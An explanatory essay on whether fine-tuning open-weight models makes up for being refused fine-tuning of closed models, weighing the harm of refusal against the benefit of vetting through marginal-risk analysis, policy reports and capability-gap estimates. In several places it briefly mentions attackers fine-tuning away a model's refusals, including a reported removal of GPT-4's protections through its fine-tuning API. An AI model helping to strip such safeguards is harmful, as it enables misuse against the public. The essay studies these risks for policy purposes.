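# Whether open-weight models make up for being refused fine-tuning of closed AI models

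## What closed-model fine-tuning offers, and who is refused it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on new data or rewards to change what it knows or does. Who can do it depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service or a cloud company's. They can fine-tune it only if the developer sells or grants them access to fine-tuning. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it and train it further, subject to its licence.

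Some researchers and small firms cannot fine-tune the closed model they want. Can they get what they need by fine-tuning a strong open-weight model instead? When closed developers vet applicants, they check who each applicant is and what the model is for before granting access. Do the same open-weight models already give attackers what this vetting is meant to withhold?

In an invented example, the developer of a closed model turns down two applicants for fine-tuning. The first is a ten-person firm that sells software for turning doctors' notes into billing codes. Prompting the model gets too many codes wrong, so the firm wants to train it on a few thousand corrected records. The second is a university group that wants to know whether a commercial chatbot's refusals survive further training on harmless material, which it can test only by training the chatbot. The firm doesn't much mind whose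 model it uses, so an open-weight model with similar performance may serve it almost as well. The group can run its experiment on an open-weight model, but the results would be about that model rather than the commercial product. Someone who wants a model stripped of its refusals, and who would have failed any check, can download the same open-weight model as the firm.

The firm and the group are both excluded customers, meaning they have a legitimate purpose but cannot fine-tune the closed model they want. Their substitute is their best remaining alternative, which may be using an open-weight model, only prompting the closed model, or neither.

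### What the training changes

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights in small steps to make the wanted tokens more probable. There are two main ways to specify which tokens are wanted.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of the tokens in those answers. *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk by Zi and Hang of OpenAI's technical staff, compares this to teaching the model to parrot. Supervised fine-tuning works well for classifying text, summarizing, translating, and matching a house style, but less well when the answer takes many steps to reach.

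Reinforcement fine-tuning is meant for that kind of task. The customer supplies problems and a grader, which is a procedure that scores answers, but doesn't have to write example answers. The model attempts each problem many times, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable.

Makora, a firm that builds tools for writing GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), used the method on GPT-5. Good kernels are mostly proprietary, so there were few examples to imitate. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,162 examples in a public kernel dataset, against more than 96 million samples of ordinary Python in another collection. The grader compiled and ran each kernel, and gave zero to any that failed to compile or produced a wrong result. A correct kernel scored σ(1 + *s*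 − 1.8), where *s* is its speed relative to the kernel that the standard PyTorch compiler produces, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct kernel as fast as the compiler's therefore scores about 0.55, and one three times as fast scores about 0.90. Training raised the share of kernels that were correct at the first attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%, and the share that ran faster than the compiler's from 14.8% to 21.8%. Makora reported these figures about its own product, though the test problems come from a public benchmark.

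The same arithmetic shows why the starting model matters. If a model almost always fails, almost every attempt scores zero and training has almost nothing to reinforce. Tehrani and colleagues also tried Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and found that the reward soon stopped rising. They give no scores for those runs and mention no attempt with the largest open-weight models, so the result is evidence only against the smaller ones.

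Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, so much commercial fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. LoRA replaces a *d* by *k* weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* by *r*, *A* is *r* by *k*, and *r* is a small number. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with *r* = 16, this means training 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Microsoft uses LoRA for the models it tunes for customers, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. Customers who are refused fine-tuning of a closed model can still use LoRA on an open-weight one.

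### What the customer controls

A fine-tuning API is a service through which customers train a variant of a closed model without receiving its weights. The customer picks a base model from a list, uploads a file of examples and chooses a training method. The customer also sets the number of passes through the data, the number of examples per update and the size of each update. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least 10 examples and suggests starting with 50. Reinforcement fine-tuning adds a grader, which the customer has more freedom to design. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes graders that match text, use another model to assign a score, or run the customer's Python code in a sealed environment with no network access. OpenAI's newer version for agents (models that act through software tools) lets the model call the customer's own tools over the internet during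 training, so the customer can keep the workings of those tools private.

A finished job returns a model ID, which the customer uses in later requests. OpenAI also returns measures of loss and accuracy and keeps the last three checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model during training. The customer never gets the tuned weights, so they cannot move the model to another host, examine what training changed inside it, or keep running it after the developer retires the base model. Some of the developer's safeguards also still apply. For instance, when a customer pauses a job at Microsoft, the company runs safety evaluations before it releases a usable checkpoint.

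The billing firm could accept nearly all of this, though it would worry about the retirement date. The university group would find it more limiting, because it could see what the chatbot says after training but not what changed inside it.

### What can be tuned, developer by developer

OpenAI has sold fine-tuning for many of its models. Its list of retirements, *Deprecations*, includes tuned versions of babbage-002, davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) added GPT-4o in August 2024, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini came later. By May 2026 the choice had narrowed. A customer noted in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that supervised training was possible only on the GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement training only on o4-mini. OpenAI's public fine-tuning documentation did not list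 any model in the GPT-5 family.

The best overview for Anthropic and Google is a late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. The comparison includes Amazon as a host, since its Bedrock service offered tuning of an Anthropic model. Microsoft sells tuning of OpenAI's models through Foundry, its cloud service for AI. Microsoft's own list dates from May 2026.

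| Service | Closed models customers could tune | Method | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, directly | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | Supervised | No newcomers since 7 May 2026 |
| OpenAI, directly | o4-mini | Reinforcement | No newcomers since 7 May 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the three GPT-4.1 models | Supervised | General availability in May 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini | Reinforcement | General availability in May 2026 |
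| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Private preview |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised | On offer in late 2025 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash-Lite and Pro | Supervised | On offer in late 2025 |

The Google and Amazon offers were still running in May 2026, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), an article for Tessl, a company that sells tools to developers. The article does not name the models.

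At the time of the institute's comparison, Anthropic's leading model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the company allowed tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, which the institute describes as older and smaller. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5, and it publicly offered tuning of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Google offered tuning of its leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strongest closed models have therefore not always been out of reach, and a firm that OpenAI turned away in late 2025 might have done well to try Google before an open-weight model. However, Google offered only supervised fine-tuning, which would have been of little use to Makora.

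### The end of OpenAI's public service

OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning platform in three steps, which OpenAI set out in May 2026:

- On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one.
- On 2 July 2026, so did organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will lose it too.

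Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. Tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano are due to shut down on 23 October 2026. Because o4-mini was the only model open to public reinforcement training, the reinforcement half of the service in effect ends about eleven weeks before the official date. As of August 2026, OpenAI had set no shutdown date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. It recommends that customers with a tuned GPT-4.1 nano move to GPT-5.4 nano, which they have no public way to tune.

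In an email to developers that Sawers quotes, OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning. None of these stated reasons concerns misuse. They may well hold for many customers, though some objected. They are harder to reconcile with Makora's result, in which training raised GPT-5's performance on a specialised task by 33 percentage points. Later models may have closed part of that gap through prompting alone, but Makora's figures do not cover them.

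Microsoft is keeping the older models available for longer, mainly for existing customers. In February 2026 a Microsoft employee announced that current customers could continue to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Under the schedule Microsoft published in June, existing customers can train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. Everyone else, including new customers, can train a model only until its base version retires, which is 1 October 2026 for GPT-4o, 14 October for the GPT-4.1 models and 16 October for o4-mini.

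Unless Microsoft adds another closed model to its public tuning list, such a newcomer will then have only open-weight models to choose from: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b.

### Arrangements for selected customers

While the public service offered older models, a smaller group of customers was training newer ones. OpenAI had first tested reinforcement fine-tuning in closed previews with chosen firms, including Thomson Reuters and the legal software company Harvey, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. It then opened the method to outside developers on o4-mini, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was in private beta that October, with "dozens of customers" helping to refine it before a wider release. No public record of that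 wider release is known, and Sawers writes that OpenAI will add no new models to the platform while it winds down.

Microsoft also had a private preview. In *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*, Microsoft employee AliciaFrame (2025) invited readers to request access to reinforcement training of GPT-5 for agents. Microsoft warns that GPT-5 support "might not be available in your subscription". Neither company states its conditions for accepting or declining requests.

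Zi and Hang name some of the companies that received the agent version: Cognition, Cosine, Mako (their name for Makora), Ambience, Genspark and Rogo. Ambience had almost exactly the same problem as the invented billing firm. It had to match a patient's diagnosis to one of about 70,000 billing codes, and training improved its accuracy score by five points and cut its average response time by 18%. Cognition, which makes a software-writing agent, gained about five points from 100 examples and about ten from 1,000. OpenAI picked these cases to promote the product, and the speakers do not always say which base model a customer used, but the cases still give some idea of what a rival outside the programme goes without.

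These privileges may not last long either. OpenAI will retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. If the private beta follows the same rule as the public service, models tuned on that version will stop working then. It is not publicly known whether selected customers can fine-tune a newer model.

As of early October 2026, no developer is publicly known to offer fine-tuning of its strongest models through a vetted programme with stated conditions that a university group or a small firm could apply to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic do vet organisations that want to use powerful models for defensive security work, through Trusted Access for Cyber and Project Glasswing respectively. A customer who passes can send prompts to such a model but gets no right to train it, so the university group would still be unable to run its experiment. Microsoft lists Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic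 model, as a "gated research preview", but no Claude model appears among those that Microsoft lets customers tune.

### Refusal and withdrawal

A firm can be refused fine-tuning in two ways. The developer can decline that firm while serving its competitor, or it can withdraw the service from everyone. The firm goes without the tuned model either way, and that loss may be the same in both cases. In the first case, though, the firm also has to compete against a company that has a tuned model, and a substitute that is nearly as good may not be enough to make up for that disadvantage.

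The comparison comes out differently for the university group. If the developer refuses only this group, another group may still do the study. If it withdraws the service altogether, no outsider can do the study, but the question also matters less, because customers can no longer weaken the product's refusals by retraining it. The question still matters wherever a private programme continues, and there only the developer and the customers it has chosen can investigate.

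Withdrawing the fine-tuning API takes it away from malicious and honest customers alike, so any safety benefit does not depend on the provider telling them apart.

OpenAI is winding down fine-tuning in two stages, first refusing some customers and then closing its public service to all of them. From 7 May 2026 to 6 January 2027, access depends on a customer's history with the platform, so a new billing firm cannot buy fine-tuning that an established competitor can. After that, neither can buy it from the public service, and the competitor keeps an advantage only if it has a place in a private programme or an older account with Microsoft.

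## How a substitute changes the harm of refusal and the benefit of vetting

What a refusal costs depends on how good the refused customer's substitute is. What vetting achieves depends in the same way on the substitute left to the attacker it stops. The harm of refusal and the benefit of vetting are therefore both differences:

- Harm of refusal = value of the tuned closed model − value of the best substitute
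- Benefit of vetting = chance that vetting stops the attacker × (damage with the tuned closed model − damage with the attacker's best substitute)

The harm of refusal, counted per legitimate customer refused, depends on how much worse the open-weight substitute is than the tuned closed model for that customer's work. The benefit of vetting, counted per attacker who applies, depends on how much worse the substitute is for the attacker's purposes. Either one is zero if the substitute is at least as good as the tuned closed model for that use.

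### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The firm's row shows each option's value after costs, and the attacker's row shows the damage the attacker could do with that option.

| | Tuned closed model | Tuned open-weight model | Prompting the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 100 | 75 | 70 |
| Attacker | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Without open-weight models, the firm's best substitute is prompting, so the harm of refusal is 100 − 70 = 30. If the firm can tune an open-weight model instead, the harm falls to 100 − 75 = 25. The open-weight model is worth 75 to the firm but reduces the harm by only 5, because the firm would have got 70 from prompting anyway. A success story about a firm that moved to an open-weight model can mislead readers about this reduction if it leaves out how well prompting had worked for the firm.

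Suppose vetting stops 80% of attackers. Without open-weight models, its benefit is 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4. With them, its benefit falls to 0.8 × (10 − 8) = 1.6. Open-weight models therefore reduce the harm of refusal by a sixth and the benefit of vetting by three quarters.

Now suppose the open-weight model is much worse at the attacker's task and allows 1 unit of damage instead of 8. The attacker would do better to prompt the closed model, which allows 2, so the benefit of vetting returns to 6.4. The harm to the firm stays at 25 because its billing task hasn't changed.

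Weighing the harm against the benefit also requires deciding how much a unit of the firm's lost value matters relative to a unit of damage. If they matter equally and there are no open-weight models, vetting is worthwhile when more than 4.7 attackers apply for each legitimate firm it refuses (30 ÷ 6.4). An open-weight model that is good at the attacker's task raises this threshold to 15.6 (25 ÷ 1.6), and one that is bad at it lowers the threshold to 3.9 (25 ÷ 6.4). So open weights can make vetting much harder to justify, or slightly easier. The scale of the damage can matter more than these differences. If every number in the attacker's row were a thousand times larger, as someone worried about biological weapons might think, vetting one attacker would do as much good as refusing 64 firms does harm, even when the open-weight model is nearly as good for the attacker (1,600 ÷ 25).

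### Whether attackers really switch

The benefit formula assumes that a thwarted attacker moves to the best substitute. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine a closely related assumption in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They ask when a company could weaken its safeguards without adding to total risk because a rival's equally capable model has weaker ones. For misuse, attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the last one unlikely.

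When any of these conditions fails, vetting recovers some of its benefit. Suppose half the attackers don't realise that an open-weight model would meet their needs, and use prompting instead. The average damage after a refusal is then 5, and the benefit is 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 4. Or suppose every attacker knows about the open-weight model, but could do 12 units of damage by combining it with the tuned closed model. The benefit is then 0.8 × (12 − 8) = 3.2, twice the original figure. Switching costs also restore some of the benefit. Williams and colleagues expect them to be low in most cases, but relatively high for someone moving from a closed model to an open one.

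Monitoring by the developer has the opposite effect. If fear of detection cuts what an attacker can do with the tuned closed model from 10 to 8, and the attacker can do just as much with an unmonitored open-weight model, then vetting prevents no further harm.

### An apparent dilemma

One argument seems to show that vetting is either useless or harmful, however good open-weight models are. If they are good enough for the people a developer excludes, they are also good enough for attackers, so vetting protects nobody. If they aren't good enough, exclusion hurts people with legitimate purposes.

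The argument works best when customers and attackers want the same thing from a model. A security company and an attacker might both train a model to find flaws in software, and an open-weight model that is nearly as good as the closed one for the company will be nearly as good for the attacker. Even then, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a better substitute reduces the harm of refusal as well as the benefit of vetting. If the open-weight model's value rises to 98 for the company and 9.8 for the attacker, the benefit of vetting falls to 0.16 and the harm of refusal falls to 2, so there is little reason either to vet or to object to vetting. If open-weight models are poor for everyone, refusal does hurt customers, but vetting also prevents real damage, which may be greater than the harm of refusal.

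The dilemma doesn't hold when the two groups need different things. Some attackers need help with a problem that only the strongest models can solve. An open-weight model might be good enough for the billing firm but useless to these attackers, in which case vetting would do the firm little harm and still provide a lot of protection.

Conversely, an open-weight model that is a poor substitute for the university group may still be enough for an attacker who needs only a mediocre model that doesn't refuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes a misuse that requires very little capability, which is making sexual images of real people without their consent. People can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and many of these models can run on a phone or laptop. Vetting customers of a closed image model would do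 little to prevent this, however much it hindered the researchers it turned away.

Some attackers can also tolerate a worse model than a business can. Kapoor and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw in a piece of software, while the defender has to guard against all of them. Suppose a tuned closed model produces a working exploit in 20% of attempts and a tuned open-weight model in 10%. After 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99% with the closed model and 88% with the open one. A model that succeeds half as often per attempt is therefore nearly as useful, provided the attacker can easily tell a success from a failure. The billing firm doesn't have this advantage because it would have to check every code by hand, and neither does an attacker who gets only one attempt.

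A single figure for how far open-weight models trail closed ones is therefore not enough to judge both the harm of refusal and the benefit of vetting. The firm needs to know the gap on tasks like its own, and anyone assessing the vetting needs to know the gap on the attacker's task.

### What a refused customer loses

The harm formula represents the loss as a single number, but a refused customer can lose four different things: capability, competitive position, knowledge of the closed model itself, and fair treatment.

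Of the harms of refusal, lost capability is the easiest for a substitute to repair. The tuned open-weight model may even be the better product. Kapoor and colleagues describe fine-tuning through a closed developer as more restrictive and costly, and limited to what the developer has chosen to implement. A customer with the weights can also compress the model and keep confidential records on its own machines, which matters in health care and finance. A billing firm that handles patients' notes might accept somewhat lower accuracy to keep those notes in-house, in which case refusal would not harm it. But developers of open-weight models generally don't get the user feedback and interaction logs that help closed developers improve their models, so a firm that has caught up may fall behind again.

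The firm's disadvantage against rivals allowed to fine-tune the closed model is harder to repair, because it depends on the gap between their products. If a hospital buys whichever product assigns codes most accurately, the billing firm loses the contract with a score of 75 just as it would with a score of 70. The rival can also use the open-weight model, and will choose whichever model is better. The open-weight model therefore removes this harm only if it matches the tuned closed model or is cheap enough for the firm to compete on price.

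An open-weight model can't replace what a refused researcher would have learned about the closed model itself. For instance, Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's trained protections through its fine-tuning API, and experiments on Llama could not have established that this was possible. But an open-weight model is often better for studying language models in general. Some work on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) requires the weights, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers make studies harder to replicate by regularly retiring models. So the university group loses a lot if it is studying a closed product, but may lose nothing if it is studying how models refuse requests.

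A refusal can be unfair even when a good open-weight model makes it matter less. Suppose a developer rejects the university group because an earlier paper embarrassed the company. The remedy for that unfairness would be published conditions, reasons for each refusal and a way to appeal. Open weights do weaken the power that developers have through such decisions. Kapoor and colleagues argue that closed developers decide unilaterally what behaviour is acceptable from their models, whereas people who build on open-weight models can decide for themselves.

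The harm formula covers lost capability and, if we measure value in profit, the disadvantage against rivals. It leaves out unfairness. It also leaves out most of the lost knowledge, because that loss largely affects users who would have wanted to know about the product's weaknesses.

### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the risk that a release or service adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. The benefit formula applies this idea to one attacker at a time. Kapoor and colleagues used marginal risk as the basis of a six-step framework for judging the misuse of open models. The 25 co-authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations with a stake in open models, though the framework doesn't rest on the assumption that open release is safe.

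The paper allows for different baselines, including comparing open release with access to a closed model through an API. The same steps can therefore help assess what unvetted fine-tuning of a closed model would add in a world that already has open-weight models, though the paper did not set out to judge such fine-tuning.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is and what resources they have. With fine-tuning, an attacker might train away a model's refusals, or might train in a skill that the model lacks. Removing refusals can take very few examples, but teaching a skill requires good data, which the attacker may not have. A government agency might get past an identity check by using a front company, while a lone individual might not.

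2. Establish the existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues ask what attackers can do without open models. For fine-tuning, the baseline is what they can do without tuning the closed model, which includes tuning an open-weight one, tricking the closed model with clever prompts, and using a search engine. An open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can the internet. A tuned closed model that only repeats what a tuned open-weight model would say adds no marginal risk by doing so.

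3. Establish the existing defences. Some of these belong to the developer, such as screening training files, testing tuned models before customers can use them, and monitoring requests. Others lie outside it, such as spam filters, software patches and criminal law. Vetting deserves credit only for the attackers whom these defences would have missed, so the 80% in the worked example should be lower if other safeguards would have stopped many of the same people.

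4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A direct test would give similar people the same harmful task and the same budget, and compare those who can tune the closed model with those who can tune an open-weight model or only prompt. Telling good uses from bad is difficult even with full monitoring, because looking for software flaws with a closed model isn't necessarily misuse. A training file full of such flaws looks much the same whether it comes from a security company or a criminal, which is a reason to check who the applicant is as well as what they upload.

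5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Providers have an advantage here, according to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal for graded access to AI. They argue that a provider can detect an attack through a fine-tuning API and revoke access, while nobody can do either once an attacker has the weights. This lowers the cost of admitting the wrong person and so weakens the case for very strict vetting. However, revocation doesn't take back what the attacker has already learned, and detection in principle is not detection in practice. Kapoor and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that closed access is safer without checking how well its defences work.

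6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For fine-tuning, the most important assumption is probably how long the closed model will stay ahead on the attacker's task. In the worked example, vetting loses three quarters of its benefit when the open-weight model's figure for the attacker rises from 1 to 8. A vetting rule that made sense when a model was new may make little sense a year later.

Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to grade seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded only that those six could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. In two preliminary analyses of their own, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for non-consensual sexual images and low for the automated discovery of software flaws. They made the judgement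 about software flaws in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so it provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and proprietary models. It also warns that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can further weaken the model's protections. The attacker's substitute is therefore the most useful modified version available, which may be much more dangerous than the version the developer tested.

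Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or include the harm of not releasing. For fine-tuning, the harm of refusal is part of what the framework omits.

### The US government's version

A US executive order of October 2023 called for a Commerce Department report on powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and built the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), around marginal risk. The report covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are, or could easily be modified to be, good at tasks that pose a serious security risk.

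NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- The risk is greater when the weights of such a model are widely available than when they are not.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- The risk comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

NTIA applies the same conditions to benefits. It includes the last condition because nobody can easily "un-release" a model, so a restriction works best on models that are not yet out. Likewise, vetting can only deny attackers whatever the closed model offers beyond the weights they already have.

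NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter advises the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor the risks and preserve the option to restrict them later. The monitoring would include measuring how long capabilities in leading closed models take to appear in open ones. NTIA says the government should consider stepping in once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits.

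The report mentions the fine-tuning of closed models in an appendix on how an agency might respond if AI made it easier to build a weapon. The appendix uses a grid that combines the skill a person would need with how easily they could buy the materials. One possible response is to put security controls on fine-tuning through an API with certain kinds of data, such as biological or chemical data. The grid includes this option where, for example, an ordinary person could build the weapon from lightly regulated materials, but not where the seller of the materials is heavily regulated. NTIA offers the grid as an illustration of how to decide, not as a recommendation. The controls depend on the type of data, not the customer's identity, so a developer could impose them without turning away the billing firm or asking much about it.

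NTIA admits a weakness in its approach. Researchers mostly test models that are already released, so evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter adds that little is known about how different safeguards compare in effectiveness, and that the safeguards available to closed models might add a lot of protection. If they do, an attacker could do much less than expected with a tuned closed model, and vetting would prevent less harm.

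### The rising baseline

If developers keep judging risk by comparison with existing models, they can end up accepting almost any level of it. In the worked example, an attacker can do 10 units of damage with a tuned closed model and 8 with a tuned open-weight model. Suppose a developer decides that a benefit of 1.6 is too small to justify vetting, and stops. A year later, open-weight models have reached 10 and the developer's new model allows 12. The benefit of vetting is still 1.6, so the developer still doesn't vet. If this continues, the benefit stays the same each round, but by the tenth round an attacker can do 28 units of damage with the closed model and 26 with an open one.

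David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argues in an essay called *marginal risk is bs* that a developer can pass any marginal test by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, they add 10% between them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the point to open weights, calling it a "slippery slope" to judge each release against the previous one. The problem can worsen when companies also count the models they expect from competitors. Each may then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes.

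According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models by October 2025. OpenAI's framework at that time let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards at once, but OpenAI could lower them further each time the other developer did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind's framework for letting a comparison with competitors justify deployment.

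One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a scenario in which nobody uses a language model, drawing on historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how much language models add. Under this method, the tenth round of the worked example would look much worse than the first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says fixed standards could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also accepts that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep", and leaves the choice between the two open.

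Developers can use both baselines, because they answer different questions. A developer deciding whether to vet customers this year has to count the open-weight models that attackers can already download. Measured against a fixed baseline, vetting would appear to prevent damage that attackers can do anyway. A fixed baseline is the right one for judging whether the total risk has become unacceptable. The danger is in treating an estimate of what vetting would change as if it showed whether the total risk is acceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Developers have been slow to settle on a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes their baselines as inconsistent.

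An exchange under Krueger's essay shows how much the two answers can differ. Krueger had suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter replied with a hypothetical case with three developers, each 80% likely to build an AI capable of killing everyone and only 10% likely to have made it safe by then. The first to succeed decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89%, with three developers and (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or about 86%, with two. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, far below a third of the total. Krueger accepted that his estimate had been too simple. But the example is hardly reassuring about the third developer, and the commenter agreed that such a calculation leaves out the chance that all three might coordinate and stop.

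A developer that knowingly helps an attacker may share the blame even if an open-weight model would have helped just as much. Williams and colleagues imagine a comparable case in which a worker is employed at five asbestos mines over a career, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could claim that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference, yet some courts would hold every mine liable. NTIA uses marginal risk to avoid treating open models more strictly than equally risky alternatives, but it similarly cautions that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another.

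The objection is more serious for releasing open weights than for vetting fine-tuning customers, because publishing weights permanently raises the baseline for the developer's own later decisions and everyone else's. A developer that relaxes its vetting can tighten it again when a new model widens the gap, although it can't undo any harm done in the meantime.

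## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in measured capability

The worked example used invented values of 100 for the tuned closed model and 75 for the tuned open-weight one. Real estimates of the gap come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with scored answers. A single benchmark soon stops distinguishing the best models because they all score close to 100%, so following the gap for several years requires combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41, according to the *Overview* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

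### How scores become points

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the technical paper behind it, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. Each model has a capability *C*, which is its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

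σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where σ is the logistic function, as in Makora's grader. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. For example, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

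Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This lets it compare two models that were never run on the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they were run on. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the gap between the best closed model of June 2024 and the best one of August 2025.

An 8-point gap can look large or small depending on the test. On a benchmark whose difficulty lies halfway between two models 8 points apart, the models should score 70% and 30% if the slope matches ARC-AGI's, but 58% and 42% if it matches WeirdML's. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of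 attempts. If that relationship still holds, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

### How points become months

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch tracked the best score to date among all models and among open-weight models, and measured how much later the open-weight models reached each level. It counted a statistical tie as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. Open-weight models trailed by about 7 points on average, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap varied a lot over the period, and Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until o1-mini came out in September 2024.

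In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models overall by four months and 8 points on the index, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To judge significance, it refitted the index on many resampled copies of the data and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This test is generous, because a model can pass it while probably being worse. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central score would make the lag six months.

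The 8-point gap also suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch AI later calculated that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point rise takes nearly seven months.

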